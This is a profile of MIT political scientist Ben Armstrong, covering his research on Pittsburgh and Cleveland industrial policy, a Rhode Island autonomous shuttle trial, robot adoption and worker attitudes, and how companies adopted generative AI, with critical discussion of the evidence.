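# Ben Armstrong of MIT's Industrial Performance Center: Career and Research

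## Education, a doctorate on old industrial cities, and the move to the directorship

Ben Armstrong is a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how workers, firms and regions adapt to technological change. He is executive director of MIT's Industrial Performance Center (IPC), a research centre on industry. A short biography, *Ben Armstrong*, also lists him as head of the research programme for MIT's Initiative for New Manufacturing.

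In 1989 MIT's Commission on Industrial Productivity produced *Made in America*, a report on the state of US industry, and proposed a permanent centre to continue its work on productivity, innovation and competitiveness. MIT established the Industrial Performance Center (IPC) in 1991 with the help of a large grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. By its own account, the IPC has since brought together faculty and students from all five of MIT's schools.

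### Early jobs and doctoral study

Armstrong earned his first degree at Northwestern University. Before graduate school, he helped lead a non-profit for open-source hardware (devices whose designs anyone may copy and build) and worked at Google, according to the MIT Industrial Performance Center's official biography, *Ben Armstrong*. He then went to MIT for a doctorate in political science.

There he was a graduate research fellow with GOV/LAB, a group that studies how citizens and governments deal with each other. MIT GOV/LAB's *Ben Armstrong* lists a September 2015 project on how officials perceive what citizens tell them online, compared with what they hear through traditional channels such as town hall meetings. He also studied how governments regulate new products like Uber. His main subject was already what state governments had done to help manufacturing cities move into high technology,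 which became the topic of his dissertation.

Armstrong raised the same concern in a 2016 essay for *Boston Review*, "Unraveling the Silicon Valley Consensus". The consensus is the belief that innovative cities grow faster than others, which seems to imply that a struggling city should copy Silicon Valley. Armstrong cited a count by *Slate* of thirty-one cities around the world that news outlets had called the "Next Silicon Valley", and described city governments launching incubators and hackathons in the hope that fast-growing start-ups would follow. He found little evidence that a city can become the next Silicon Valley, or that it would be better off if it did. The summary in the MIT Industrial Performance Center's *Unraveling the Silicon Valley Consensus* (2022) concludes that struggling cities should look for lessons in all directions, and "perhaps in the mirror". This is advice about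 what to stop doing, and it leaves open whether a government can help a city that has lost its main industry.

### *Brass Cities*

Nearly every American state began investing in high-technology programmes in the 1980s. Some old industrial cities later became hubs of high-wage jobs, while others stagnated. In *Brass cities*, Armstrong (2019) asked whether the programmes contributed to this difference. He identified three political obstacles to them: politicians want results before the next election, established industries capture the money, and local organisations fail to act together even when all of them would gain.

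He compared two pairs of cities that had similar prospects in the early 1980s but developed differently afterwards: Pittsburgh and Cleveland, and Albany and Rochester in New York State. He found that in Pittsburgh and Albany, the state government built a coalition of local organisations to choose projects, then monitored how they carried them out. In Cleveland and Rochester, existing coalitions and powerful incumbent industries left the state little room to do the same. The dissertation won MIT's Lucian Pye Award for an outstanding PhD dissertation in political science.

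Suzanne Berger, an MIT political scientist, advised the dissertation. She has spent much of her career studying how companies decide what to make and where, and her books on the subject include *How We Compete* (2005) and *Making in America* (2013). She later co-wrote research with Armstrong on robots in factories. In February 2026, MIT Political Science announced a cover story on her leadership of the Initiative for New Manufacturing.

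Armstrong published the Pittsburgh and Cleveland half of the argument in 2021, as an article in the journal *Economic Development Quarterly*. The dissertation speaks of "innovation policy" and the article of "industrial policy", meaning government action to build up particular industries or technologies, but the programmes are the same ones. The article compares the two metropolitan areas at the start and end of a 35-year period:

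| | Pittsburgh 1980 | Pittsburgh 2015 | Cleveland 1980 | Cleveland 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person (2015 dollars) | $28,552 | $50,756 | $30,631 | $47,783 |
| Jobs as a share of population | 46% | 64% | 52% | 62% |
| Population (millions) | 2.65 | 2.35 | 2.17 | 2.06 |
| College graduates | 14% | 33% | 15% | 29% |
| Employment in manufacturing | 26% | 6% | 30% | 10% |

Income per person grew 78% in Pittsburgh and 56% in Cleveland. Pittsburgh ranked second and Cleveland 40th among 50 large metropolitan areas for the later incomes of children born poor around 1980.

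These are real differences, but the growth rates make them look larger than the levels do. Pittsburgh started about $2,100 behind and finished about $3,000 ahead, a lead of 6%. It also lost people faster, which pushes up any figure for jobs per head. (Pittsburgh still comes out ahead without that help: the table implies that its total number of jobs rose by roughly 23%, and Cleveland's by 13%.)

### Who ran the programmes

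In the early 1980s, Pennsylvania passed the Ben Franklin Partnership and Ohio passed the Thomas Edison Program, which had similar designs. Each state paid for technology centres that would tie universities to firms, set money aside for start-up incubators, and let local partners who applied for the funds run them. Over the first four years, Ohio put in $100 million and Pennsylvania $76 million. According to Armstrong, the programmes differed in who those local partners were.

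The heads of Pittsburgh's two research universities, Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) and the University of Pittsburgh, did not get along. But Pennsylvania would fund only one centre per region and wanted local money to match its own, so in 1983 the universities applied jointly. Two years later the two men, the mayor and the county commissioners wrote Strategy 21, a plan for the region that included a research park, a supercomputer centre and a software engineering institute at CMU. No industry representative helped write it, although business leaders had long set the city's development agenda.

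Armstrong worked from archives, and the best material in the article is the letters of CMU's president, Richard Cyert. In 1981 Cyert assured the governor that CMU would "exist and prosper without help from the State". By January 1985 he was writing to the same governor about using the new software institute to benefit the whole region. Later CMU presidents kept up the commitment. Armstrong finds the lasting effect in what the universities came to see as their job, not in the buildings. About 1,000 people worked at the research park in 2007, while the metropolitan area has more than 65,000 workers in computing, engineering and science.

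Ohio handed its manufacturing centre in Cleveland to Cleveland Tomorrow, a group of business leaders. The group already had its own plan for the city, based on a study it had commissioned from McKinsey. The centre opened in 1984 with $4 million from the state and research units at three local universities. Over time the university ties dissolved and it became a consultancy for existing manufacturers. A biotechnology centre followed in 1987, with $1.5 million, but stalled almost immediately. Its manager wanted short projects that would benefit member companies, while state officials wanted lasting research capacity. Cleveland also had very few biotechnology companies that could become members. In 1988 the city's two main medical institutions announced separate research buildings, at a combined cost of more than $100 million.

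Armstrong concluded from the two cities that governments should take more care in choosing who carries out their industrial policies. Critics of industrial policy usually make a different complaint, that governments are bad at picking winners.

### The replies

The journal's editors invited critics to respond to the argument that Cleveland should have been more like Pittsburgh. The fullest reply came from Edward (Ned) Hill, who had taught at Cleveland State University for three decades. Hill (2021) argued in *Development Starts With Historical Endowments* that the two cities started from different positions. Pittsburgh had stronger technological resources, and Cleveland's institutions had to put their own business problems first. In the account of the debate by the Upjohn Institute, an employment research organisation, Hill's point about the universities is that Cleveland's Case Western Reserve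 University "is not CMU" and that four other public institutions in the region combined do not equal the University of Pittsburgh. Cleveland also had a more varied manufacturing base, so supporting it was a reasonable choice when Pittsburgh's steel industry was collapsing.

Hill accepts that policy played some part, and Armstrong accepts that endowments did. They disagree about the weights.

Armstrong had anticipated the objection. In 1983 the universities ranked above CMU included Yale, Chicago, Michigan and Illinois, and none had turned its local economy into a technology hub. Case Western's research budget was, if anything, a little larger than CMU's. In his rejoinder, *Would Pittsburgh Have Transformed Without State Intervention?*, Armstrong (2021) held that the state's partnerships "increased the likelihood" of Pittsburgh attracting technology firms, and that CMU's academic strength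 alone would not have guaranteed it.

This answers the claim that good universities are sufficient, but it is a much weaker answer to Hill's actual position, which is that Pittsburgh had more to work with. Some of the article's own figures support Hill. Pittsburgh's universities received about $48 million in federal research money in 1979, before any of these programmes existed, compared with $30 to $35 million in Cleveland. The two states' spending also differed once Strategy 21 is included, since Pennsylvania had allocated more than $280 million to its projects by 1988. That amount is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's statement that Pittsburgh's success does not trace back to an outsized investment.

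Deitrick and Briem (2021), two scholars at the University of Pittsburgh, agreed in *The Pittsburgh Transition* that the 1980s had brought new participants into the region's economic planning, but to a smaller extent than Armstrong claims. They found a smaller gap between the two regions than he did, and thought other factors in recent decades had mattered a good deal. Berglund (2022) criticised the comparison in a letter to the journal, *Toward a More Complete and Nuanced Examination*, and Armstrong replied in the same issue.

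Timing is another factor. Cleveland's income per person stayed above the average for American metropolitan areas until 2000, according to the Cleveland Fed's retrospective *Rust and Renewal*. Manufacturing losses between 2001 and 2010 then appear to have held it down. Pittsburgh had lost most of its steel jobs twenty years earlier and had less left to lose. Armstrong considered this explanation but answered that incomes in the two places were already heading in different directions by the mid-1980s, and that other steel towns, such as Youngstown and Gary, collapsed as Pittsburgh did but never recovered in the same way. Both points are fair, but neither shows how much of the 2015 gap opened after 2000.

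Armstrong first argues that state policy changed who led economic development in Pittsburgh and how the universities behaved. He supports this with letters from before and after the change and the testimony of people who were there, and the evidence is fairly convincing. He then argues that the change in leadership made the region richer. This is harder to show by comparing Pittsburgh with Cleveland, because the cities differ in their industries, their universities, their funding and the date of their worst losses, and two cases are too few to show how much each difference contributed. Armstrong and Hill disagree about those contributions, so more detail about the two cities is unlikely to settle the matter.

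The comparison is better at ruling out explanations. Ohio's programme looked much like Pennsylvania's on paper but did little for Cleveland, so a well-designed technology programme is not enough by itself. Albany and Rochester give some further support because they show the same pattern, but they too had already diverged by the time Armstrong studied them. A stronger test would compare the Ben Franklin Partnership's centres in other parts of Pennsylvania to see whether regions where universities took the lead did better, since state policy would be the same for all of them.

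Armstrong has since kept to the political half of the argument. In *Why Innovation Hubs Fail*, published in *Boston Review* in 2021, he responded to Dan Breznitz, a scholar of innovation policy who had questioned what struggling regions gain from the Silicon Valley model. Armstrong agreed that regions chase the outputs of innovation, such as large technology firms, when they should cultivate the inputs, which are skilled people and technical infrastructure. But he thought Breznitz was vague about which local organisations should do this. When the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Edsall discussed the Pittsburgh article in September 2023, Armstrong told him that in cities like Cleveland, Baltimore and St. Louis an established group of business and non-profit leaders had long decided where resources went, and had often crowded out new leaders. Edsall's column, reproduced in part in the MIT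 Industrial Performance Center's *Ben Armstrong's research featured in the New York Times* (2023), says the universities effectively displaced Pittsburgh's old corporations, while the article makes the milder claim that they led alongside business.

### Brown University and the driverless shuttle

After his doctorate, Armstrong was a postdoctoral research associate at Brown University's Taubman Center for American Politics and Policy in Providence, Rhode Island. He taught courses on technology, public policy and capitalism. He also worked with the provost on a strategy for Brown to contribute to good jobs in its region, a role similar to the one he credits CMU with playing in Pittsburgh.

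His other project there was Rhode Island's trial of autonomous vehicles, which he worked on as a fellow, according to The Policy Lab's *Ben Armstrong* page. The trial began in May 2019 with a free six-passenger electric shuttle, nicknamed Little Roady, on a 5.3-mile route with twelve stops. An attendant rode along to take the wheel when necessary. The IPC describes the route as the longest for driverless public transit in the United States up to then. The pandemic cut the trial short in spring 2020, and ordinary shuttles took over the route.

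The researchers surveyed riders and people nearby, and ran separate surveys of 500 Rhode Islanders and 1,000 Americans. About four in five people who knew Little Roady were interested in riding it, but only 28% of respondents in the statewide and national surveys had any interest in riding an autonomous vehicle. As an experiment within those two surveys, the researchers gave some respondents press coverage to read. Favourable coverage did not change interest, and coverage of the drawbacks lowered it further. The Policy Lab's *Will you let a robot give you a ride?* suggests on this basis that letting people see the technology may win more support than information campaigns do. That may be true, but the local respondents were a convenience sample, and many had chosen to board the shuttle, so the gap between the local and wider surveys does not measure the effect of exposure.

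Armstrong wrote the final report, *A Rhode TRIP*, with Marini, Simpson and seven others. Published in April 2022, it found that ridership and reliability improved over time and that incidents were infrequent and mostly minor. Observers on board recorded why the shuttle switched to manual driving. The most common reason, at about 30% of 434 observations, was a turn across traffic without a protected signal. Under the contract, the operator, May Mobility, shared so little data that the researchers could not determine how well the technology performed or its true cost to the public.

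### Return to MIT

By the summer of 2021, Armstrong was back at MIT as a research scientist at the IPC. Elisabeth Reynolds, the center's executive director since 2010, left that year to work on manufacturing policy at President Biden's National Economic Council, according to her biography in the MIT Industrial Liaison Program's *2019 MIT Work of the Future in London*. Armstrong took over as interim executive director. He wrote the IPC's *Report to the President for year ended June 30, 2021*, an annual report to MIT's president, and the following year's report.

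Armstrong's full appointment came between 2021 and 2023, but no public announcement dates it. MIT Technology Review's short biography, *Ben Armstrong*, still includes the word "interim" but is undated. The earliest biography without the word may be the Manufacturing Leadership Council's author page, *Ben Armstrong, Ph.D*, which accompanies an article of March 24, 2023, though an editor could have updated his title later. Edsall's column of September 13, 2023 is firmer evidence, since it gives his title as executive director, without "interim".

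## Robots and workers: the studies with Suzanne Berger and Julie Shah, 2021 to 2024

Back at MIT, Armstrong began to study how individual factories adopt new technology. In early 2022 he and Berger published "The Puzzle of the Missing Robots", a peer-reviewed teaching case for undergraduates in MIT OpenCourseWare's *MIT Case Studies in Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing*. According to the MIT Industrial Performance Center's summary of the case (2022), the puzzle is that most American factories, especially small and medium-sized ones, have few robots or none, despite a popular belief that automation, and robots above all, threatens to displace a large part of the American workforce.

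### Why so few factories had robots

Berger had come across the puzzle while leading factory visits for the Task Force on the Work of the Future, which MIT convened in 2018. Before the pandemic, her team visited 44 manufacturers in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona, 34 of them with fewer than 500 employees. The team asked managers what technology they had bought in the past five years and what had happened to the person who used to work on the old machine.

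The visitors expected robots, and Berger, Sanneman and colleagues (2020), in *Manufacturing in America*, reported finding very few. One Ohio car-parts supplier had 105, after Japanese companies had bought it. The other small and medium-sized firms in Ohio had acquired one robot between them in five years, those in Arizona three, and those in Massachusetts one. Nearly all the firms had bought other new equipment or software, such as computer-controlled cutting machines. (The team did not count these as robots because they cannot switch to a different kind of task.)

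The main reason is that small manufacturers make many different parts in small batches, while a robot pays for itself by repeating one operation on a large order. The purchase price is also only about a quarter of the cost of installing a robot. The rest goes on programming it and fitting it in with conveyors, cameras and safety fences, and much of this work has to be redone if the robot is given a different task. An Arizona company told the researchers that "hubris" was why it took almost seven years to find the one operation its robot could do well.

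Gent Machine, a 55-employee company in Cleveland, shows why an owner might decide against robots. *The robot apocalypse is hard to find*, Aeppel's 2021 Reuters report on the MIT visits, describes how Gent won a contract to make battery-pack fasteners for Tesla, which became its largest customer. Gent twice considered automating the assembly line, but Tesla never promised to keep buying for long enough to justify the robots. Tesla ended the contract after eight years. Gent had also spent $1.6 million on a computer-controlled cutting machine, which reduced the time per part from 38 seconds to 7, and it was able to use that machine to make another part. A robot assembly line for Tesla's fasteners would have been harder to reuse.

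This caution makes sense for each firm but may hurt the industry. Berger and colleagues cite a preliminary analysis in which Armstrong found that plants with more than 500 workers had sales per employee about 22% higher than smaller plants in the early 1970s, and 96% higher by 2012. Sales include the value of parts bought from suppliers, so some of the gap may come from large plants using more purchased parts.

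The sample of 44 firms is too small to show how common robots are nationally, and it is skewed towards surviving firms because over half had taken part in an earlier MIT study. In his slides *Positive-Sum Automation?*, Armstrong (2022) uses national data from the US Census Bureau for 2018, when about 10% of manufacturing firms had robots, 39% had specialised equipment and 42% had specialised software.

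The 10% is a share of firms, so a ten-person workshop counts as much as a carmaker. Manufacturers with fewer than 500 workers make up 98% of establishments but employ only 43% of the workforce, and big companies buy most of the robots. The share of factory workers whose employer has a robot is therefore probably well above 10%. Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues found in *Robot Hubs* (2023) that robots also cluster geographically, and that some places have far more of them than their industries and manufacturing employment would predict.

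Armstrong was still using the 10% figure in March 2023. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts new robots instead. Stackpole reports in *How companies can pursue 'positive-sum automation'* that, by this count, installations in North America rose 31% in 2021. The share of firms with robots may have risen much less, because installations also rise when existing users buy more.

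### Julie Shah and positive-sum automation

Armstrong's main collaborator in this work is Julie Shah, an MIT professor of aeronautics and astronautics who develops robots that use AI. She leads the Interactive Robotics Group at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and is faculty director of the IPC. She and Armstrong lead the Work of the Future Initiative, the successor to the task force.

In 2022 they launched the Automation Clinic, which sends researchers and students to companies to see how they get new technology to work. According to the MIT Industrial Performance Center (2023), the clinic has studied projects at more than 20 organisations. It turns them into case studies for engineers and managers.

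Armstrong and Shah set out their general argument in a 2023 *Harvard Business Review* article, "A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots". When a firm automates a repetitive process, it produces more, but it also arranges the process around the machine, so any later change to the product, or even an adjustment for a worker's comfort, becomes more expensive. They call this trade of flexibility for productivity "zero-sum automation", and use "positive-sum automation" for getting both. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Shah called the failure to see the trade-off "nearly ubiquitous".

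In the 2022 talk that Stackpole reports, Armstrong gave the example of a mid-sized Ohio manufacturer that wanted to add a shift but could not find the workers. It bought a collaborative robot, which can work close to people, and consultants set it up. After they finished, nobody on the staff could program the robot, and it sat idle.

The firm had bought the robot to save labour, but a new robot requires more labour at first. Armstrong explained in the Manufacturing Leadership Council's *M2030 Perspective* that the production team has to redesign the job of loading the machine, then program the robot to do it at least as well as a person. This can take months of trial and error. Even a firm that hires outside specialists needs someone who can fix the robot when it stops or reprogram it when the process changes.

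The article proposes three remedies, which the MIT Industrial Performance Center's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* (2023) summarises:

- **Buy robots that line workers can train and debug.** With a simpler programming system, the Ohio firm's own operators might have kept its robot running.
- **Let the people who do the work help choose what to automate.** Armstrong's example is a hospital system that trained its administrative staff to program software for their own routine tasks. They automated the work they liked least.
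- **Measure the whole process.** A robot may be fast at its own task while the line loses hours between tasks. One small manufacturer tied bonuses to the total hours that its automated machines spent cutting, which gave workers a reason to shorten the changeovers. It also raised its minimum wage to $30 an hour because the jobs now required more skill.

Shah described a factory where this seemed to be working. A worker who now oversaw several robots told the researchers that he could spend 20% of his time thinking about how to improve the process.

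The diagnosis is better supported than the remedies. Berger's visits, Armstrong's Ohio case and Gent's decision are all evidence that changing what a robot does is costly. The evidence for the remedies comes mostly from firms where things went well, which the clinic deliberately seeks out. It is hard to say how much the remedies help without knowing how many other firms tried them and failed. None of the examples includes a measured gain in both productivity and flexibility.

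The meaning of "positive-sum" has also changed. In the 2022 talk, Armstrong described the zero-sum view as one in which companies gain and workers lose. The 2023 article is about a firm's productivity and flexibility, and by 2024 he and Shah were using "positive-sum" for change that benefits both employers and employees. A firm's gains may not benefit its employees, since a factory could become more productive and flexible with half the staff.

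### What 9,000 workers expected

Workers' reactions to robots differed sharply between the factories the researchers visited. At a New Hampshire maker of cutting tools, an employee who had never seen a robot in his first years of factory work was teaching his colleagues to use them. An aerospace manufacturer in Ohio named its robot to make it more welcome, but workers could load parts faster than it did, and some feared for their jobs.

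To find out what explains such differences, Armstrong and Shah designed a survey with three MIT doctoral students, Valerie Chen, Alex Cuellar and Alexandra Forsey-Smerek. The polling company Ipsos carried it out in January 2024. Amazon, a large user of warehouse robots, paid for the survey, although the researchers state that they worked independently. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a sample of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, but the country figures add up to 8,868, of whom 4,833 were American.

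The survey had more than 200 questions about people's tasks, employers and attitudes. In the central questions, respondents rated how new technology and automation affected five aspects of their own work, on a five-point scale from negative to positive. The table gives the share who answered positively minus the share who answered negatively, in percentage points.

| | Safety and comfort | Pay | Autonomy | Advancement | Job security |
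|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 32 | 4 | 23 | 37 | 1 |
| France | 29 | 5 | 16 | 23 | 9 |
| Germany | 33 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 11 |
| Italy | 46 | 18 | 40 | 36 | 14 |
| Japan | 34 | 7 | 16 | 25 | 2 |
| Poland | 48 | 17 | 25 | 43 | 49 |
| Spain | 37 | 13 | 30 | 37 | 20 |
| United Kingdom | 29 | 3 | 19 | 34 | 1 |
| United States | 30 | −1 | 14 | 35 | −5 |

Optimists outnumbered pessimists almost everywhere, by a wide margin on safety and advancement (the chance to learn skills and grow in a career) and by much less on pay and job security. Americans were the most pessimistic about pay, autonomy and job security, despite reporting the highest job satisfaction of the nine countries. The paper doesn't explain why Poland's 49 for job security is so far above the rest.

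The researchers tested 18 hypotheses. One was that workers in countries with strong welfare systems would worry less about their jobs. In the table, workers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain do appear less worried than those in the United States, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for other characteristics. Another hypothesis was that workers in more market-driven economies would expect more help with comfort and advancement. The researchers count this as supported, but the regression they rely on measures overall attitudes, and in it Australians, Britons and Americans were slightly less positive.

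Individual traits predicted more. Workers were more optimistic if they:

- liked their jobs and felt that their employer valued them
- tended to trust people
- often solved complex problems at work
- already worked with robots, AI or other automation
- wanted to learn new skills and move up.

People who called themselves strong advocates of technology at work were the most optimistic, which is almost true by definition. Most of the differences were small. Feeling valued by an employer, for example, was associated with a rise of about 0.1 points on the five-point scale. All the factors together explained about 17% of the variation in attitudes.

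The survey partly supports economists' long-held view that routine jobs are the most exposed to automation. Workers who did a lot of routine work and little problem-solving were the only ones to expect a net loss in pay and job security. Those who did a lot of both were among the most hopeful, perhaps because they expected machines to take over the routine part. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that employers could design more jobs that combine routine work with problem-solving.

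They also report that less educated Americans are often more optimistic, contrary to the idea that technology favours the educated. This finding weakens or vanishes if the analysis simply compares people with and without a college education. The gap in optimism about job security was large among Black workers (14 points without college, 3 with it) and Hispanic workers (15 and 1), but white workers expected a small loss at either level. On advancement, however, college-educated workers in every group were more hopeful. The researchers had not expected the difference by race and had no clear explanation for it.

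The survey also included an experiment in which everyone read about Alpha, an imaginary technology that their employer was about to introduce. Some learned that the employer had already made its plan, others that it wanted their feedback, and others that they could earn a bonus by using Alpha to work more efficiently. The bonus made people more positive, though only by 0.05 points on the five-point scale. Asking for feedback had no positive effect. This is some evidence against the second of Armstrong and Shah's remedies, but, as the researchers point out, a sentence about feedback in an online survey is much weaker than real influence over a machine. The remedy also depends partly on workers knowing which tasks to automate, which the experiment did not test.

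A survey of attitudes records what people expect, and they may be wrong. This one covered only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost work to a machine and not found more. About four in five respondents did office work, so their answers provide little evidence about robots in factories. Answers also depended on how the question was asked. When the researchers showed people pictures of two humanoid robots, 57% agreed that one would displace jobs and 58% agreed that the other would. A single survey also can't show whether working with robots makes people optimistic or optimists seek out jobs with robots.

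### Do robots reduce employment overall?

Armstrong said in the 2022 talk that "we don't see automation displacing workers", because firms that invest in robots or advanced software become more profitable and hire more people. He also thinks that American firms have too little automation and that many cannot grow because they cannot find staff. He adds that in the factories and offices he has studied, companies that tried to cut their workforce with technology found it difficult.

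The main objection is that a factory that automates may grow by lowering its prices and taking orders from rivals, which then lay people off. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo looked for the combined effect by comparing local labour markets across the United States, and found that employment and wages fell where exposure to robots was greater. Visits to firms that bought robots cannot rule out such layoffs, because they would happen at other firms.

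Automation's contribution to the decline in American factory jobs is a separate dispute. The World Economic Forum's *This is why the US isn't ready for automation* (2017) drew on Acemoglu and Restrepo's research to argue that people blame trade with China too much and automation too little. Berger and colleagues instead attribute the loss of five million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2016 mainly to cheap imports, citing research by Susan Houseman showing that productivity rose only in computers and electronics. Even if they are right about that period, robots may still reduce employment where firms adopt them.

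In *Robots and Firm Investment*, Benmelech and Zator (2023) used data from several countries and German administrative records. They found that firms invest in robots when they have trouble finding workers, and employ more people afterwards, as Armstrong says. But total employment fell modestly in the industries and regions most exposed to robots. Robots accounted for less than 0.3% of spending on equipment, which may partly explain why the effect was small. On this evidence, Armstrong is right about the firms that adopt robots, but his claim does not extend to workers as a whole.

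Robots may not be the cause of job growth even at the firms that adopt them. Berger's team found that small manufacturers often bought equipment only when they had a new order that required it, so new orders could explain both the robots and the hiring. The Ohio supplier with 105 robots increased its workforce there from 120 to 260, but its new Japanese owners had also brought it into their own supply networks. If the orders from those networks had previously gone to other American suppliers, some of the new jobs in Ohio replaced jobs elsewhere.

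## Companies' experiments with generative AI, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the year after the release of ChatGPT, Armstrong began to study how companies use generative AI. He took the questions he had asked about robots in factories to offices, hospitals and shops. In remarks quoted in Briefly's *Ben Armstrong of MIT on the Future of Work*, he said robots and generative AI need people for different reasons. Robots are rigid, so workers have to reprogram them when the job changes, whereas generative AI is flexible but workers often have to check that its output is accurate and relevant.

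### The working group

Armstrong led the MIT Working Group on Generative AI and the Work of the Future with Julie Shah and Kate Kellogg, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management. Google, which sells generative AI, and the Siegel Family Endowment funded the group. According to the MIT Industrial Performance Center's *The Working Group*, the group aimed to find out how generative AI could make firms more productive while giving workers better and more flexible jobs, a combination Armstrong and Shah call positive-sum automation.

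In *Bringing Worker Voice Into Generative AI* (2024), an early paper from this work, Kochan, Armstrong and colleagues drew on more than 50 interviews with academics, managers, AI experts and labour leaders. They argued that generative AI suits "bottom-up" use, in which employees find their own uses for a tool. They also expected that AI would be more likely to help workers than replace them if workers were involved in defining the problem. Much of the evidence for this came from earlier technologies.

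Kellogg is an ethnographer who studies workplaces by spending long periods inside them. She has observed teams building and introducing AI at large hospital systems such as Duke Health and Mass General Brigham, according to MIT Better World. In August 2024 she, Armstrong, Shah and their MIT colleague Retsef Levi published *Implementing Generative AI in U.S. Hospital Systems*. They distinguished generative AI from "narrow" AI, which makes one kind of prediction, such as whether a mammogram shows cancer. They also warned that new hospital software meant to reduce doctors' paperwork had often added to it.

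The group published its main findings in April 2026 in *Humans in the Loop*, by Armstrong and Shah, with Kellogg and nine others as contributors. Between 2023 and 2025 the researchers conducted dozens of interviews at more than 20 companies and held events with people from more than 50 organisations. The companies came from four groups of industries: healthcare and life sciences; retail; finance, insurance and real estate; and manufacturing. Some agreed to be named, and the others have Greek letters as pseudonyms.

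### What companies used the tools for

Many companies first banned ChatGPT from their networks because they feared employees would give away confidential data, and then moved quickly to provide a safe version. In April 2023, executives at Lambda, a Fortune 500 insurer, asked for an internal chat tool by May 1. Thousands of employees were soon using it after a ten-minute tutorial. Lambda's AI team also received more than 300 proposals for specific applications that year, and about thirty went into use.

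Armstrong and Shah found that most applications, whatever the industry, addressed one of three problems. The **bottleneck problem** is a growing backlog of near-routine tasks that take some skill and keep experts from more valuable work. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital network, doctors were spending their evenings writing up visits and answering patients' messages. Such messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, according to an analysis cited by HIT Consultant (2026). The network tried one tool that drafts replies to patients and another that turns a recording of a visit into a medical note. In a test by the network's researchers, 58% of the AI's draft replies were acceptable without editing, but 7% were unsafe if sent unedited. A doctor therefore has to read every draft, and saves time only if reading and correcting it is quicker than writing a reply.

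The **cafeteria problem** arises when one document needs knowledge from many specialists. The name comes from employees who said they would go to the cafeteria to find the right person to ask. Bristol Myers Squibb (BMS), a drug company, has this problem when it applies for approval of a new medicine. The paperwork once took up to 12 months after a clinical trial, and the industry had reduced this to about six. BMS hoped to cut it to three or four months with a tool that drafts sections from its internal documents, in effect predicting what each specialist would have written.

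The **learning curve problem** is the time a person needs to become competent in an unfamiliar field. At Gamma, a commercial property company, brokers who wanted market figures had to ask a technical team to get them from a database. Gamma planned a tool that would let brokers request the figures in ordinary language. It first tried its broker tools on its best performers, which did not work, partly because those brokers already had extensive contacts and experience. Less experienced brokers needed different features and seemed to have more to gain.

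### From doing the work to supervising it

In most of these applications, workers do less of a task themselves and spend more time overseeing a machine that does it. Engineers call this supervisory control, and the overseer is the "human in the loop". Pilots have worked this way since the early autopilots of the 1950s, and machinists since computers began controlling their mills, but it is fairly new to doctors and lawyers.

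Supervisory jobs vary widely in quality. People who run complex systems in nuclear power and aerospace tend to have interesting, well-paid work. Those who watch over automated factory machines often earn less, and employers have trouble filling these jobs. Armstrong and Shah see a similar range emerging with generative AI, from tedious checking of text to skilled troubleshooting.

They also found reasons to worry about what workers would lose. In an experiment they cite, students who used ChatGPT for a research task remembered less of their work than students who used a search engine or only their own memory. Someone who works this way for years may never learn the job. One financial organisation told the researchers that its teams seemed to be collaborating less as they used more generative AI. People learn from each other by asking around in the cafeteria, even though it takes up colleagues'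 time.

### Which projects lasted

At first, companies judged their tools by how many employees used them. After about a year, finance departments began to demand evidence of a return, which was hard to produce. A worker who finishes a task sooner saves the company money only if the spare time goes to something useful. The researchers found no company with a method for valuing the general chat tools that employees used as they liked, and one manufacturer had stopped trying to measure productivity gains from generative AI.

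The projects that matured had several things in common:

- They addressed a problem that the company had been trying to solve before generative AI arrived.
- They combined generative AI with other technology. Zeta, a technology company, used a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) to sort customers' questions, but older software to send fixed answers, because it could not predict what the model would write.
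- They often had the support of experts close to the work.
- Their teams persisted. BMS was ready to abandon its drafting tool until a company programme helped the team improve it in two-week rounds.

Hospital note-taking fits this pattern, since doctors had long wanted to spend less time on notes. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that by June 2025, nearly two-thirds of American hospitals using Epic, an electronic health records system, had adopted AI for note-taking or were adopting it. The savings per visit are modest, according to HIT Consultant, so the tool's popularity does not prove a large gain in productivity.

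The list is plausible, but Armstrong and Shah do not report how many abandoned projects had the same features. Without that number, it is hard to tell whether the features caused the success.

### Three hypotheses about generative AI

Armstrong and Shah set out to test three popular predictions about how generative AI would differ from earlier technologies.

Armstrong and Shah saw no significant layoffs and mostly gradual changes to jobs, despite a prediction that generative AI will change the workforce faster and more drastically than past technologies. The companies did adopt it faster than those technologies. Software teams had slowed their hiring of junior staff, though it was unclear whether this was because of what AI could already do or what employers expected it to do. Job ads for customer service were also falling, but the decline began a year before ChatGPT came out.

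Another is skill levelling, in which a technology helps less skilled workers more than highly skilled ones. Computers since the 1980s have mostly had the opposite effect, known as skill bias. Early experiments in writing, consulting and customer service found that generative AI helped the weakest performers most. In the companies, the effect depended on the problem the tool was meant to solve. Tools for the learning curve problem seemed to help novices most, but tools for the other two often favoured experienced workers, who could tell whether the output was right. Novices at BMS, for example, could not safely use the drafting tool because they would not recognise a bad answer about a drug trial.

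The last prediction is that skill with AI will matter more than knowledge of a field, so newcomers can overtake experienced people and firms. The researchers found no strong evidence for this. Some companies with disorganised data hoped that AI would make sense of it, but the researchers found no case where this had worked. They said that start-ups taking customers from established firms would be evidence for the prediction, but they studied mainly established firms, so they could not test it fully.

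### Gradual change and employers' choices

Armstrong argues that new technology usually changes work gradually, and that employers largely decide whether the change is good for workers. The argument is strongest as a claim about companies, because a company has to reorganise its processes, data and jobs before it can make full use of a new tool, and a better AI model does not do all of this for it. Adoption was also uneven. *How is this time different?*, an interim summary of the group's research, gives a rough estimate that 5% of the workforce wrote half of all prompts.

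The same technology can also change jobs in different ways. One customer service department might have a chatbot answer most questions, while another might use AI to help its staff answer harder questions than they could before. Some software engineers said they could do a week's work in a fraction of the time. That might mean smaller teams, but some companies planned to use the time saved on projects they had been putting off.

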